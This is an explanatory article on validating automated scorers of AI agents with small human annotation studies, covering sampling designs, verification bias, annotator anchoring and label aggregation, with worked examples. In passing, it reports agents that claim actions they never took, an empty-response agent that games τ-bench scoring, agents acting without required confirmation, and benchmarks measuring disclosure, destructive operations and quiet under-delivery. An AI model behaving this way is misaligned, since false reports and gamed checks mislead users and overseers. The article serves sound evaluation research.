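# Validating automated scorers of AI agents with small human annotation studies

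## Scorers, human labels and the study that compares them

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a shop's order database, to work on a task over many steps. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and report how often the agent succeeds. Some also report how often it did something unsafe. An automatic procedure called a scorer usually decides these outcomes, rather than a person. It may be as simple as a text comparison or as elaborate as a second language model that grades the agent's work. Each quantity that a scorer reports, such as task success or unsafe action, is a metric.

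Scorers make mistakes, and the people who build them often check them against human judgment. In such a check, called a validation study, they ask people to judge a few dozen to a few hundred records and publish the share on which the people and the scorer agree. A record is whatever unit the study scores, which may be an agent's whole run, one step of it, or one item of a rubric. These studies are cheap to run and easy to report, and readers tend to take high agreement as a reason to trust the scorer in general, but whether that trust is justified depends on details that the agreement figure leaves out.

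### What there is to score

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark of customer-service tasks. In one task, a language model plays a customer, Mei Davis, who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order. If she has to choose, she wants the option that saves her more money, but she also wants to know how much each would save. The agent under test has to find the order, calculate both savings, explain the restriction, and get her confirmation before calling the tool that records the return.

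Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the transcript of such a run from its outcome. The transcript holds every message, tool call, tool result and piece of reasoning. The outcome is the state of the environment at the end, here the contents of the order database. The two can differ, as when an agent writes that it has booked a flight but the database holds no reservation. Web agents produce large transcripts. For *AgentRewardBench* (2025), Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues stored a screenshot, two structured descriptions of the page, the agent's stated reasoning and its action at each step.

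Reviewing agent runs by hand takes a lot of time. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), three experts spent 89 hours reviewing 496 runs of tool-using agents, or 10.8 minutes per run. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl et al., 2025) collected 21,730 runs, with 2.5 billion tokens (word fragments) of model calls, at a computing cost of about $40,000. At 10.8 minutes each, reviewing those runs would take one person about 3,900 hours, or two years of work, and would cost more than producing them at any wage above roughly $10 an hour. This estimate is crude because the tasks differ. It may well be low for computer-use agents, whose runs can last hundreds of steps, according to *OSWorld-Pro* (2026).

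People label a few runs and software scores the rest. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues say that the tools evaluators use to handle the volume of runs also need to be evaluated.

### Kinds of scorer

The oldest scorers are rules and tests. A rule compares text. In the Mei Davis task, the agent's messages must contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64", the two amounts she asked about. A test runs code. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the scorer applies the agent's patch and runs a test suite. Rules and tests cost little, and most give the same verdict every time, but they can reject valid answers in forms their author did not foresee. Lù and colleagues describe an agent that was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It named Acadia National Park in a full sentence, but the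 rule required the name alone, so the run counted as a failure. Tests can also be too lax. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) recount in *Veritas* that 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and discarded 68.3% of them before the 500 were drawn from the remainder. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong patches.

A scorer that compares final states does not assess what the agent says. In τ-bench, the scorer checks that the final database is identical to the one the correct actions would have produced, regardless of how the agent got there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could therefore issue Mei Davis's return without her explicit confirmation, against the shop's policy, and still pass. An agent can also pass by doing nothing when the right outcome is an unchanged database. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building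 Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks, some of which are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. It scored 38%, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) uses only the final-state check for conversational agents, but acknowledges that this check does not measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction.

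An LLM judge is a language model with a prompt and a rubric, a written list of what to check. It receives some version of the run and returns a verdict. It can handle questions that string and database comparisons can't answer, including whether Mei Davis said yes before the agent acted. Its characteristic weakness is relying on the agent's own account of events. In one run that Lù and colleagues examined, the user had asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent put the right box in the cart and stopped, but the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it and marked the run a success. Because an agent can write "the booking is canceled" without canceling anything, Zhang and colleagues, whose software writes scorers automatically, give the database precedence over the transcript whenever both bear on a requirement.

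Many benchmarks now mix these methods. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) pairs a check of the final state with LLM judges that assess the agent and the simulated customer. A benchmark's scoring methods can also change while its name stays the same. Until March 2026, τ²-bench, the successor of τ-bench, scored its retail tasks with a database check and a check for required outputs. A new release then combined the database check with statements for an LLM to judge on 112 of 114 tasks. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents the change, notes that only 40 of those 112 tasks have any statements to judge, and keeps its comparisons within one release. A validation study needs the same care, because its result applies to the version of the scorer that the researchers tested.

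### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what its users claim. Vaghasiya and colleagues give an example of each property failing. In a τ²-bench task, a user cancels two reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708, but the scoring rule required the string "1628", a total that includes the cancelled flights. The rule will fail that correct answer every time, so it is perfectly reliable but not valid. LiveMCPBench, which uses an LLM judge, has a reliability problem. Over 23 full reruns of one setup on the same 95 tasks, the score ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, so a score from a single run depends substantially on luck. Both the agent's behaviour and the judge's varied between reruns, so the spread cannot be attributed to the judge alone. Measuring the judge's share would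 require scoring the same stored runs repeatedly.

A validation study mainly tests a scorer's validity, and it does so only by comparing the scorer's output with human labels. If the labels are wrong, agreement with them is weak evidence that the scorer is valid.

### From sample to published sentence

Researchers begin an annotation study by choosing which records to label. *iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark of phone assistants that adapt to their user, sampled 100 runs. *iOSWorld* (2026), also about phone agents, used 128 runs, all from one configuration of one model. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), which is about chat replies rather than agents, sampled 320 responses, chosen to cover each model, task and type of user challenge.

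People then judge the records, preferably using the scorer's instructions and without seeing its verdicts. Their judgments become the reference labels used to decide whether the scorer's verdicts are right or wrong. Studies vary a lot in who provides these labels. In *iPrefBench*, two annotators each labeled a different 50 runs, so every reference label is one person's opinion. Vaghasiya and colleagues used three experts and a procedure for settling disagreements among them.

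Next the researchers count how often the two sets of verdicts match, separately for each metric, because a scorer can do well on one metric and poorly on another. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) compares an LLM judge with people on 117 runs and reports Cohen's kappa for each metric. Kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, ranges from 0.64 to 0.86 on the part of the data used for development.

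The last step is to report the agreement in the paper. *iPrefBench* reports 97.0% agreement on whether the agent completed the task and 95.7% on single rubric criteria. The 97.0% means that the judge and the annotators differed on three of the 100 runs. It does not show whether the judge passed three failed runs, failed three successful ones, or did some of each.

### A running example

In this invented example, a team uses an LLM judge to flag unsafe runs of an agent that handles customer requests. A run is unsafe if the agent does something the company's policy forbids, such as issuing a return without the customer's confirmation. The team draws 300 runs at random and treats each run as one record. People label all 300 and call 30 unsafe. The judge flags 21 of those 30 and 9 of the 270 that people call safe. The team writes that "the judge agrees with humans on 94% of cases".

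| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer: unsafe | 21 | 9 | 30 |
| Scorer: safe | 9 | 261 | 270 |
| Total | 30 | 270 | 300 |

Every figure that such a study reports for a yes-or-no metric comes out of these four inner cells. The agreement rate is the share of records on which scorer and reference label coincide:

(21 + 261) / 300 = 94%

Prevalence is the share of records that are positive according to the reference labels. "Positive" means unsafe here, so prevalence is 30 / 300 = 10%.

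Sensitivity is the share of the records people call positive that the scorer also calls positive. It answers the question of how much unsafe behaviour the judge catches:

21 / 30 = 70%

Specificity is the same share for negatives, the safe runs that the judge leaves alone:

261 / 270 = 96.7%

Precision starts from the scorer's side. Of the records that the scorer calls positive, it is the share that people also call positive:

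21 / 30 = 70%

Most of the 94% agreement comes from safe runs that the judge did not flag, which make up 261 of the 282 matches. The team presumably cares most about the 30 unsafe runs, and the judge missed nine of them.

Sensitivity and precision are equal here only because the judge flagged exactly as many runs as people did. In real data they often differ. Lù and colleagues had experts label 1,302 runs of web agents, with "positive" meaning success. The benchmarks' own rules had a precision of 83.8% and a sensitivity (which the paper calls recall) of 55.9%. Runs that the rules marked as successful usually were, but the rules missed nearly half of the real successes. The most precise of the LLM judges, built on GPT-4o, had a precision of 69.8% and a sensitivity of 83.1%. The judges used models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better. These errors biased the reported averages.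 For one agent on WebArena, a benchmark of self-hosted websites, the success rate was 42.3% by the experts' labels, but the rules underestimated it at 25.6% and the judge overestimated it at 50.0%.

In the invented study, people and the judge each label 10% of the 300 runs unsafe, but they disagree on 18 runs. The rates match because the judge misses nine unsafe runs and wrongly flags nine safe ones. This is harmless for a team that only publishes the overall rate on these runs. But a team that uses the flags to decide which runs to investigate will spend time on the nine safe runs and never open the nine unsafe ones.

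### Four claims

A sentence like "the judge agrees with humans on 94% of cases" can stand in a paper as support for quite different claims:

1. *The scorer matches people on these records.* This is a count, 282 of 300, and the study settles it.
2. *The scorer's metric average is accurate.* The team wants to report an unsafe rate for all the agent's runs, including those that nobody labelled. That takes a sample that stands for the rest and errors that keep cancelling there as they did in the 300. It also takes a confidence interval, a range that allows for the luck of the draw.
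3. *The scorer compares agents correctly.* The invented study contains one agent and so has no direct evidence on this. On WebArena, the experts of Lù and colleagues placed an agent built on GPT-4o ahead of one built on Qwen2.5-VL, by 42.3% to 33.3%. The rules and the GPT-4o judge both reversed the order.
4. *The scorer measures the construct.* The construct is the property that the metric is meant to capture, here safety, as distinct from the procedure that produces the number. Agreement with people supports this claim only as far as the people's labels capture safety themselves. Suppose that the annotators and the judge both read the transcript and neither looks at the database. An agent writes that it has cancelled a booking, and it has not. Both mark the run as fine, and the agreement rate goes up.

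## Which records are labelled

The team in the invented example drew its 300 runs at random. Many validation studies choose records another way, usually because a random sample contains too few of the records that matter most. The judge's sensitivity of 70% was estimated from only 30 unsafe runs, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 52% to 83%. Other ways of choosing records can narrow that interval, but they change what other figures in the same study mean, and readers can't detect the change from the published percentages alone.

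### Random samples

In a simple random sample, every record in the pool has the same chance of selection. The shares in the sample then estimate the shares in the pool, so the team can calculate agreement rate, prevalence, sensitivity, specificity and precision directly from the four cells. The drawback is that people may have to label many runs to find enough unsafe ones. At a prevalence of 10%, they would have to label about 1,500 random runs to find 150.

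A random sample also supports conclusions only about the pool it was drawn from. The runs in *iOSWorld* all came from one model, so no way of sampling them could show how the scorer treats another model's behaviour.

### Equal numbers of safe and unsafe records

Suppose the team instead obtains 150 runs that people call unsafe and 150 that they call safe. The judge has the same error rates as before, so it catches 105 of the unsafe runs and wrongly flags five of the safe ones. Sensitivity is still 70%, but its interval narrows to about 62–77% because the estimate uses five times as many unsafe runs. Specificity is still 96.7%, but precision is 105 / 110, or 95%, compared with 70% in the random sample.

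The judge has not improved. Among the agent's real runs there are nine safe ones for every unsafe one, and each of the nine is an opportunity for a false alarm. In the balanced sample there is only one. Anyone who knows the real prevalence can work out the precision for the original mix:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

= (0.70 × 0.10) / (0.70 × 0.10 + 0.033 × 0.90) = 70%

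The team fixed the prevalence at 50% when it built the sample, so it has to estimate the true prevalence from another source. The agreement rate also falls, from 94% to 83%, because half the records are now unsafe runs, on which the judge is less accurate. Kappa also depends on prevalence.

*Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) uses this design. The benchmark puts an agent in a simulated office and varies how its user and fellow agents treat it and what its memory contains. LLM judges then decide, separately, whether the agent disclosed protected information, carried out a destructive operation, or quietly delivered less than the user asked for. For each outcome, three experts labelled candidate records until they had 100 safe and 100 unsafe ones. The judge Luo and colleagues chose matched the experts on 98.0% of the records for disclosure, 97.5% for destructive operations and 95.0%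 for under-delivery.

These figures are good evidence that the judge can separate safe from unsafe records. They are much weaker evidence of how far to trust a single flag, because the benchmark is far from balanced. Averaged over the six models tested, the judged rate of disclosure ranged from 2.4%, when fellow agents urged caution, to 63.6%, in a condition that combined two bad influences. An accuracy of 98.0% means four errors in 200 records. The paper also reports F1, which combines precision and sensitivity, but F1 rounds to 98.0% however those four errors divide into misses and false alarms. If two were false alarms, the judge wrongly flags about 2% of safe runs, which could account for most of the 2.4% but would hardly matter in the 63.6% condition. If all four were misses, there is no sign of false alarms in either condition. The four cells of the confusion matrix for each outcome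 would show which case is closer to the truth.

If a team builds a balanced sample by labelling random candidates until it has enough unsafe ones, it ends up with a large surplus of safe ones. All the candidates together are a random sample, so the team can estimate prevalence and precision from them without further labelling. Discarding the surplus saves no work. The team with 1,500 labelled runs would get the same sensitivity interval from all 1,500 as from the balanced 300, and a better estimate of specificity. *Workerville* does not give the number of candidates in its account of judge validation. A team that looks for unsafe runs among those the scorer has already flagged has far fewer to label, but it will mostly find the kinds that the scorer catches, so its estimate of sensitivity will be too high.

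### Sampling by the scorer's verdict

A scorer costs little to run, so researchers often run it on every record first and then use its verdicts to choose which records people label. This causes a problem that medical statisticians call verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of the prostate-specific antigen (PSA) blood test, which doctors use to screen for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold, such as 4 ng/ml, so there is little information on how many men below it have cancer. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains that if only patients with a positive test receive the definitive check, sensitivity comes out too high and specificity too low. Similarly, a team that reviews only the runs its judge flagged will find none that the judge missed,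 so the judge's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

Labelling some records that the judge flagged and some that it didn't solves this problem. Suppose the agent has produced 3,000 runs and the judge has flagged 300 of them. The team labels 150 flagged runs and 150 unflagged ones, drawn at random within each group. If the judge makes errors at its usual rates, people label 105 of the flagged runs and five of the unflagged ones unsafe. Precision is 105 / 150, or 70%, and needs no adjustment because the labelled flagged runs are a random sample of all flagged runs.

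Sensitivity is a different matter. Taken from the same labels it would be 105 / 110, or 95%, which is far too high. The team labelled half of the flagged runs but only one in 18 of the 2,700 unflagged ones, so it saw a much larger share of the judge's catches than of its misses. To put this right, each labelled flagged run has to stand for two runs and each labelled unflagged run for 18:

unsafe runs caught: 105 × 2 = 210

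unsafe runs missed: 5 × 18 = 90

sensitivity: 210 / (210 + 90) = 70%

In general, let q be the share of all records in the pool that the scorer calls positive. Let a be the share of labelled scorer-positive records that people also call positive, which is the precision, and b the share of labelled scorer-negative records that people call positive. Then

sensitivity = q × a / (q × a + (1 − q) × b)

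specificity = (1 − q) × (1 − b) / ((1 − q) × (1 − b) + q × (1 − a))

The denominator of the first formula is the prevalence. Medical researchers call this the Begg and Greenes correction. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes how it uses the proportions among patients whose true condition doctors have verified to estimate the expected numbers among the rest.

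The same judge looks quite different in the raw labels of the three designs:

| Computed from the raw labels | 300 at random | 150 unsafe, 150 safe | 150 flagged, 150 unflagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 94% | 83% | 83% |
| Share unsafe | 10% | 50% | 37% |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 70% | 95% |
| Specificity | 96.7% | 96.7% | 76% |
| Precision | 70% | 95% | 70% |

The reweighting assumes that labels are missing at random, the term used by Arifin, Yusof and Nadaroglu (2025) in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling*. Among agent runs with the same verdict, the chance of being labelled must not depend on whether the run is unsafe. The assumption fails if annotators prefer short transcripts and long runs are more often unsafe than short runs with the same verdict.

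Annotators also have to check flagged and unflagged runs equally well. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal results. Only 57 of them had angiography, the definitive test, and doctors used a different standard for the other 74. When positives get a better check than negatives, sensitivity and specificity both come out too high. The same could happen to a team that opens the order database for flagged runs but only skims the transcripts of the others.

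Reweighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of uncertainty. Five misses in 150 unflagged runs are compatible with a true rate from 1.4% to 7.6%. That range alone allows a sensitivity between 51% and 84%, which is no better than the simple random sample allowed. A sixth miss would have lowered the sensitivity estimate from 70% to 66%, because it would have represented 18 runs. According to the title of the simulation study that used the PSA example, corrections are inadequate when there are few false negatives, as is usual for a decent scorer of rare events. The design does narrow the interval for precision, from 52–83% with the random sample to 62–77%. The best way to divide the labels between flagged and unflagged runs depends on which quantity the team needs.

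Hashemzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2026) chose records by verdict in *Dialectics of Alignment*, a study of chat replies to harmful requests. Three of the authors each labelled the same 76 replies that their GPT-4o judge had called safe and 76 that it had called unsafe. They overturned one, none and three of the safe verdicts respectively, and seven, five and fifteen of the unsafe ones. Hashemzadeh and colleagues conclude that the judge is conservative, meaning stricter than people.

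On average, people overturned 1.8% of the safe verdicts and 11.8% of the unsafe ones. Whether the judge overstates the share of unsafe replies depends on how many verdicts of each kind it gives, which varies greatly between the paper's models. It called about 83% of the base model's replies unsafe, but only 9% of those from the main safety-trained version. If both overturn rates held for both models, false alarms would make up 9.8% of the base model's replies and misses 0.3%, so the judge would be strict. For the safety-trained model, the judge would be slightly lenient, with 1.1% false alarms and 1.6% misses. Its sensitivity there would be 84%, compared with 98% in the raw labels.

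That supposition is rough, because the overturn rates themselves change with the mix of replies, so each model would need its own labels. There are also very few misses. The judge's sensitivity on the safety-trained model would be 100% by the labels of one annotator, who found no misses, and 67% by those of another, who found three. The study supports its claim about the replies it sampled but cannot establish that the judge errs on the strict side for a model whose replies are mostly safe.

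### Samples enriched with hard or rare cases

Researchers also seek out records they expect to be hard to score. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed language models for finance, had two LLM judges each score the same 3,000 responses and treated the 252 on which the judges disagreed as the hard cases. One author labelled all 252, along with 252 of the 2,748 responses on which the judges agreed. This is an efficient way to choose between two judges, because one can be right and the other wrong only where they disagree.

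Disagreements were 8.4% of the responses but half of the labels, so the labels must be weighted to give a good estimate of agreement with the human. *Damage Predicts Recovery* weights disagreements and the other responses by their frequency, and reports that the main judge matched the human on 91.4% of verdicts. Its figures imply that the unweighted result would have been about 76%. Most of the uncertainty in the weighted figure comes from the other responses, where each label represents about 11 responses.

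Researchers can calculate such weights only if a rule decided which records count as hard. When they pick records by hand, for example runs that users complained about, nobody knows how many other runs each one represents. The labels can still help people repair the scorer by revealing ways it fails, but they can't show how often it fails.

*The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used enrichment to find more positives. It reports its enriched and random samples separately, though it is not a study of agents. Volunteers either wrote stories about policy risks with an AI system or read stories by experts, and then commented on the task. A language model marked about 10% of the comments as showing an opinion settled before the experiment, so 200 random comments would have contained about 20 positives. Ashkinaze and colleagues therefore drew 100 comments at random and selected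 another 100 using the output of a draft prompt, which had marked 55 of the second 100 as positive.

κ between the model and the two human raters was 0.91 and 0.80 on all 200 comments, but 0.71 and 0.66 on the 100 random ones. Some of that drop is expected, because κ tends to fall when one category is rare, and the raw agreement rates barely changed (96.0% and 91.5% on all comments, 95.0% and 93.0% on the random ones). Another possible reason, given by Ashkinaze and colleagues, is that selecting comments by a model's label can inflate agreement with the model. The κ between the two human raters fell only from 0.83 to 0.80, which fits this second explanation. The evidence is weak, though, because the random sample held only nine to 13 positives per rater, and one of the intervals runs from 0.39 to 0.93. The lower figures are still the better guide to how well the model labelled the comments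 as a whole, although their intervals are wide.

### Records that helped to tune the scorer

Even a well-drawn sample can make a scorer look better than it is if its developers have already used the same records to improve it. Suppose the invented team reads the nine unsafe runs that the judge missed, notices that in several of them the agent asked for confirmation only after making the change, and adds a sentence about this to the prompt. When the team reruns the judge on the same 300 runs, the judge catches six of the nine, so sensitivity rises from 70% to 90% and agreement from 94% to 96%. The new sentence may well be an improvement, but the team wrote it after reading those nine runs. On fresh runs it will help only to the extent that the same kind of miss recurs, and it may cause false alarms that did not occur in the 300.

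Machine-learning researchers routinely keep a final test set that they do not use for development. Arawjo (2026) writes in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* that systems built on LLM judges rarely use separate data for aligning the judge with people and for validating it. *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* reports kappas on its development data, which may be somewhat high because the judges were developed on the same data.

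Ashkinaze and colleagues used separate comments for tuning and testing. Their raters worked out the coding rules over three rounds of 20 comments each, with half of each round enriched for positives so that there were some to discuss. They then fixed the rules and the prompt and drew 200 new comments for testing. This approach suits rare categories well, because a tuning set doesn't have to be representative and can be enriched as much as needed. Tuning and testing were still linked through Rater A, who adapted the rules into the model's prompt and was then one of the two people whose labels tested it. The model agreed more closely with Rater A than with Rater B.

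Choosing among several scorers is also a form of tuning. Luo and colleagues compared three language models as the judge in *Workerville*, using the same 200 records per outcome that served for validation, and reported the scores of the best one. If three judges were each right 96% of the time and erred independently, the best of them would still score about 97% on 200 records by luck. The inflation here is probably small. The chosen model led the runner-up by only four or five records per outcome, but it led on all three outcomes, which is less likely to happen by luck alone.

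For each run it scores, their judge also retrieves the three most similar runs from a collection that experts have labelled. Luo and colleagues kept every validation run out of that collection and had different experts label the two sets. However, each of the 210 tasks appears under 16 conditions and with six models, and other runs of the validation tasks could stay in the collection. The judge may therefore have retrieved a labelled run of the same task it was scoring. This does not harm the benchmark's own results, since the judge has the same help with all the other runs of those tasks, but the 98.0% does not show how well the judge would do on new tasks.

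### Records that drop out

Some records are left out of the agreement table because annotators split evenly or marked the run as unclear, the log is incomplete, or the judge returned no usable verdict. These records give nothing definite to compare, but the runs that people find hard to decide are often the ones that a scorer gets wrong, so excluding them tends to remove the scorer's errors from the table.

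Dropping unclear records can substantially raise a judge's measured sensitivity. Suppose that, in the running example, 20 of the 300 runs were close calls, and that the judge made ten of its 18 errors on them, missing six of the eight unsafe runs and flagging four of the 12 safe ones. If the team drops all 20 as unclear, which is less than 7% of its sample, 280 runs and eight errors remain. Agreement rises from 94% to 97%, and sensitivity rises from 70% (21 / 30) to 86% (19 / 22).

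In *Workerville*, the experts discussed their disagreements and agreed on a label for every candidate, so hard cases stayed in. The exclusion in *Dialectics of Alignment* is harder to notice. Besides safety, the study compares how informative the judge and three annotators found the 76 replies that the judge had called safe. The comparisons cover 75, 76 and 73 of these replies. The number missing from each comparison equals the number that the annotator had called unsafe, so the comparisons seem to cover only replies that both judge and annotator had called safe. At most three replies are missing, so the effect on this study is slight. In a study with more disagreement on the first question, agreement on the second would be measured on a favourable selection of replies.

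Medical researchers face the same choice with unclear test results. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* examines a needle test for breast cancer that sometimes returns "suspect" instead of a clear positive or negative. One of its methods gives suspect results their own row, expanding the usual two-by-two table to three rows by two columns. The ratio of positive results among women with cancer to positive results among women without it ranged from 16 to 603, depending on the method used for suspect results and unverified patients.

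A validation study can easily do something similar by stating how many records it excluded and why, then computing agreement twice, counting the excluded records first as errors and then as matches. For the invented team, agreement is 91% if the 20 unclear runs count as errors and 97% if they count as matches.

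## How the human labels are made

In the invented study, a run counts as unsafe if human annotators labeled it unsafe. Every figure in the table therefore depends on how the annotators worked, including what they knew about the judge and how much of each run they could see. Two teams could label the same 300 runs with equal care and still get different sensitivities for the same judge.

### What "independent" can mean

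Papers often call their annotators independent without specifying what they are independent of. Annotators should not see the scorer's verdict before they give their own, because they may adopt it when they are unsure. The invented sample contained 20 borderline cases. If the annotators had accepted the judge's verdict on all 20, agreement would have risen from 94% to 97% and κ from 0.67 to 0.85, with no change in the judge.

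Annotators should not know which agent produced a run. Suppose two agents each behave unsafely in 10 of 100 runs, but annotators label two of the more respected agent's unsafe runs as safe because of its reputation. The labels would put the agents' unsafe rates at 8% and 10%, and a judge that flagged all 20 unsafe runs would appear too strict towards the more respected agent. Deleting the agent's name from the transcript helps, though a regular user may still recognise a model from its writing.

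Annotators who can see each other's labels may copy them, so a second label adds little information. Copying also inflates the agreement between annotators, which matters if researchers judge the scorer against that agreement.

People who built the scorer also make problematic annotators, because they know what it is supposed to catch and tend to settle unclear rules the way its prompt does, as Rater A may have done in *The As-If Machine*. Their labels can still show that the scorer applies a rule as they understand it, but outside annotators are needed to show that other people read the rule the same way.

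Ma and colleagues report that three experts validated the judge in MM-ToolSandBox by labelling the same 100 runs, independently of each other and without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample held 20 runs from each of five agent configurations, and the paper does not specify whether the experts knew which configuration produced each run. *iPrefBench* does not specify whether its annotators saw the judge's verdicts.

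### When annotators see the verdict

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports labels collected both before and after annotators saw a scorer's output. The scorer, the Universal Verifier, is an LLM judge for agents that operate a web browser. It writes a rubric for each task, looks for evidence in the screenshots, and decides whether the agent succeeded.

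Outside annotators, hired through the company Browserbase, practised on ten runs with known answers and then judged 106 runs, with at least two people per run. They first gave their own verdicts, and then saw the verifier's verdict and rubric scores and answered whether they agreed. "Positive" means success here:

| | Before seeing the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 79% | 91% |
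| κ | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity | 38% | 65% |
| Specificity | 95% | 96% |

These rates imply that annotators called about 28% of the runs successful before they saw the verifier's verdict and about 16% afterwards. The verifier called about 14% successful. Annotators changed 16.6% of their individual verdicts, nearly always from success to failure.

Some of these changes were real corrections. In one task, the agent had to find a weekly house cleaner. It had set a "weekly" filter on one platform, so the annotator considered the requirement met. The annotator then saw from the verifier's output that the agent had recommended a cleaner from a different source, with no confirmation that this cleaner offered weekly visits. Other changes may reflect anchoring, the tendency of a suggested answer to pull people towards it. The annotators had just read a detailed argument for one verdict and were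 asked whether they agreed with it.

The study had no control group, so it cannot separate the two effects. Some annotators could have taken a second look without seeing a verdict, which would have shown how many changes come from looking twice. Others could have seen deliberately reversed verdicts. If they had moved towards those as well, the cause would have been anchoring.

This matters for the paper's main result, which uses the labels annotators gave after seeing the Universal Verifier's verdict. The verifier's κ against those labels is 0.58, averaged over three runs, compared with 0.26 for WebJudge and 0.13 for WebVoyager, two older LLM judges. The annotators never read the older judges' arguments, so the comparison favours the Universal Verifier. The claim that the verifier agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other also depends on these labels, since its κ was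 only 0.39 before annotators saw the verdict, against 0.57 between annotators.

The Universal Verifier also led on a second set of 140 runs, which annotators labeled in a single stage, with a κ of 0.64 against 0.44 and 0.31. But the annotators were in-house experts who followed guidelines based on the verifier's design principles, and its designer had used the same runs to improve it. The lead is probably real because it appears in both sets, but neither set gives a reliable estimate of its size.

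Asking annotators to record their own answer before they see the scorer's adds almost no work. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026), annotators checked a tool that names the mistakes an agent made. They first listed the mistakes using only the run and its subgoals, then compared their list with the tool's. They disagreed with the tool on 6% to 23% of subgoals, depending on the agent and the benchmark. At Browserbase, even in the first stage, annotators worked from the verifier's rubric, though they did not see its scores. If the rubric left out a requirement, they were likely to overlook it too.

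### What annotators see

Ma and colleagues gave their three experts exactly what the judge had, including its instructions, the criteria for completing the task and a list of the changes in the database. Because the experts and the judge had the same information, any disagreement must come from their reasoning. If the experts had had extra information, a disagreement could mean either that the judge reasoned badly or that it lacked a fact.

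The judge passed 2 of the 56 runs that most experts failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that most experts passed. The experts used the same material as the judge, so the judge had the evidence for passing those 12 runs. A better model or prompt might fix such errors, but there is no sign that more data would.

Because the experts and the judge see the same material, neither can detect what it leaves out. The judge in MM-ToolSandBox treats tool output and the state of the database as accurate, but not the agent's claims. If a tool wrongly reported success and the database record was also wrong, the judge and the experts would all pass the run. The risk is fairly small there because a list of database changes exposes most false claims.

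*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* uses an LLM judge that reads only the record of the agent's messages and tool calls and checks subgoals such as "Agent should enable Wifi". Chong and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot verify a database change that leaves no trace in that record. People who label from the same record cannot verify such a change either.

A team can measure what its annotators are missing by giving them fuller access to some of the runs. Suppose the invented annotators read only transcripts. The team randomly picks 60 of the 270 runs they called safe and has them check the order database as well. They find that three were unsafe. At that rate, about 13 or 14 of the 270 "safe" runs were unsafe, which raises the total number of unsafe runs from 30 to about 44. The judge probably missed these runs too, since it read the same transcripts. If so, its sensitivity is about 48%,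 compared with 70% in the original table.

### From several opinions to one label

Collecting one label per run requires the fewest labels. *iPrefBench* did this with two annotators who had no runs in common, so nobody can calculate how often they would have agreed. If the judge had matched one annotator better than the other, it would also be impossible to tell whether that annotator was more careful or had easier runs. Having both annotators label 20 of the runs would have required 20 more labels and given at least a rough estimate of their agreement.

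Three experts choosing between two verdicts always produce a majority. The agreement figures for each pair of experts in MM-ToolSandBox imply that all three agreed on 84 of the 100 runs and split two to one on the other 16. The judge disagreed with the majority on 14 runs. The paper compares the judge only with the majority label, so readers can't tell whether most of those 14 were split runs, where one qualified expert agreed with the judge, or unanimous runs, where the judge made a mistake that no expert made.

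Ma and colleagues had only one annotator label runs to check their second judge, which decides whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. The judge flagged 17 of the 90 runs the annotator accepted and four of the ten the annotator rejected. These disagreements may be bad errors by the judge, or the annotator may have had an unusual idea of what is plausible. Annotators were told to overlook "mild unnaturalness", which leaves a lot to personal judgment. Extra annotators would have been more useful for judging plausibility than for judging whether the agent had completed its task.

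When two annotators disagree, a third person can decide. Rosset and colleagues did this for the outcome of a run. The two annotators disagreed on 22 of the 106 runs before the reveal, so the third person settled about a fifth of the labels. For the quality of the agent's work, as distinct from its result, they took the median of the annotators' scores and counted 0.8 or more as a pass. With two annotators the median is the average, so scores of 0.70 and 0.95 produce a pass even though one annotator would have failed the run. The annotators' scores differed by 0.21 on average, enough to make many labels near the threshold depend on who was assigned.

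Annotators can also discuss their disagreements until they agree, as the experts in *Workerville* did. Discussion works well for correcting oversights, such as when one person points out a tool call that the others missed. It is less reliable when the rule is unclear, because the most confident or senior person may prevail. The team should save everyone's first labels, since agreement after discussion doesn't show how hard the runs were to label. They should also finish the discussion before anyone sees the scorer's verdicts.

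Some teams send a run to an adjudicator only when the scorer and the human label differ. This saves work, but it can raise the scorer's measured agreement and not lower it, because a mismatch may become a match while matches in which both were wrong are never reviewed. Teams could estimate how many matches are wrong by also sending the adjudicator a random sample of them, without marking which runs are matches.

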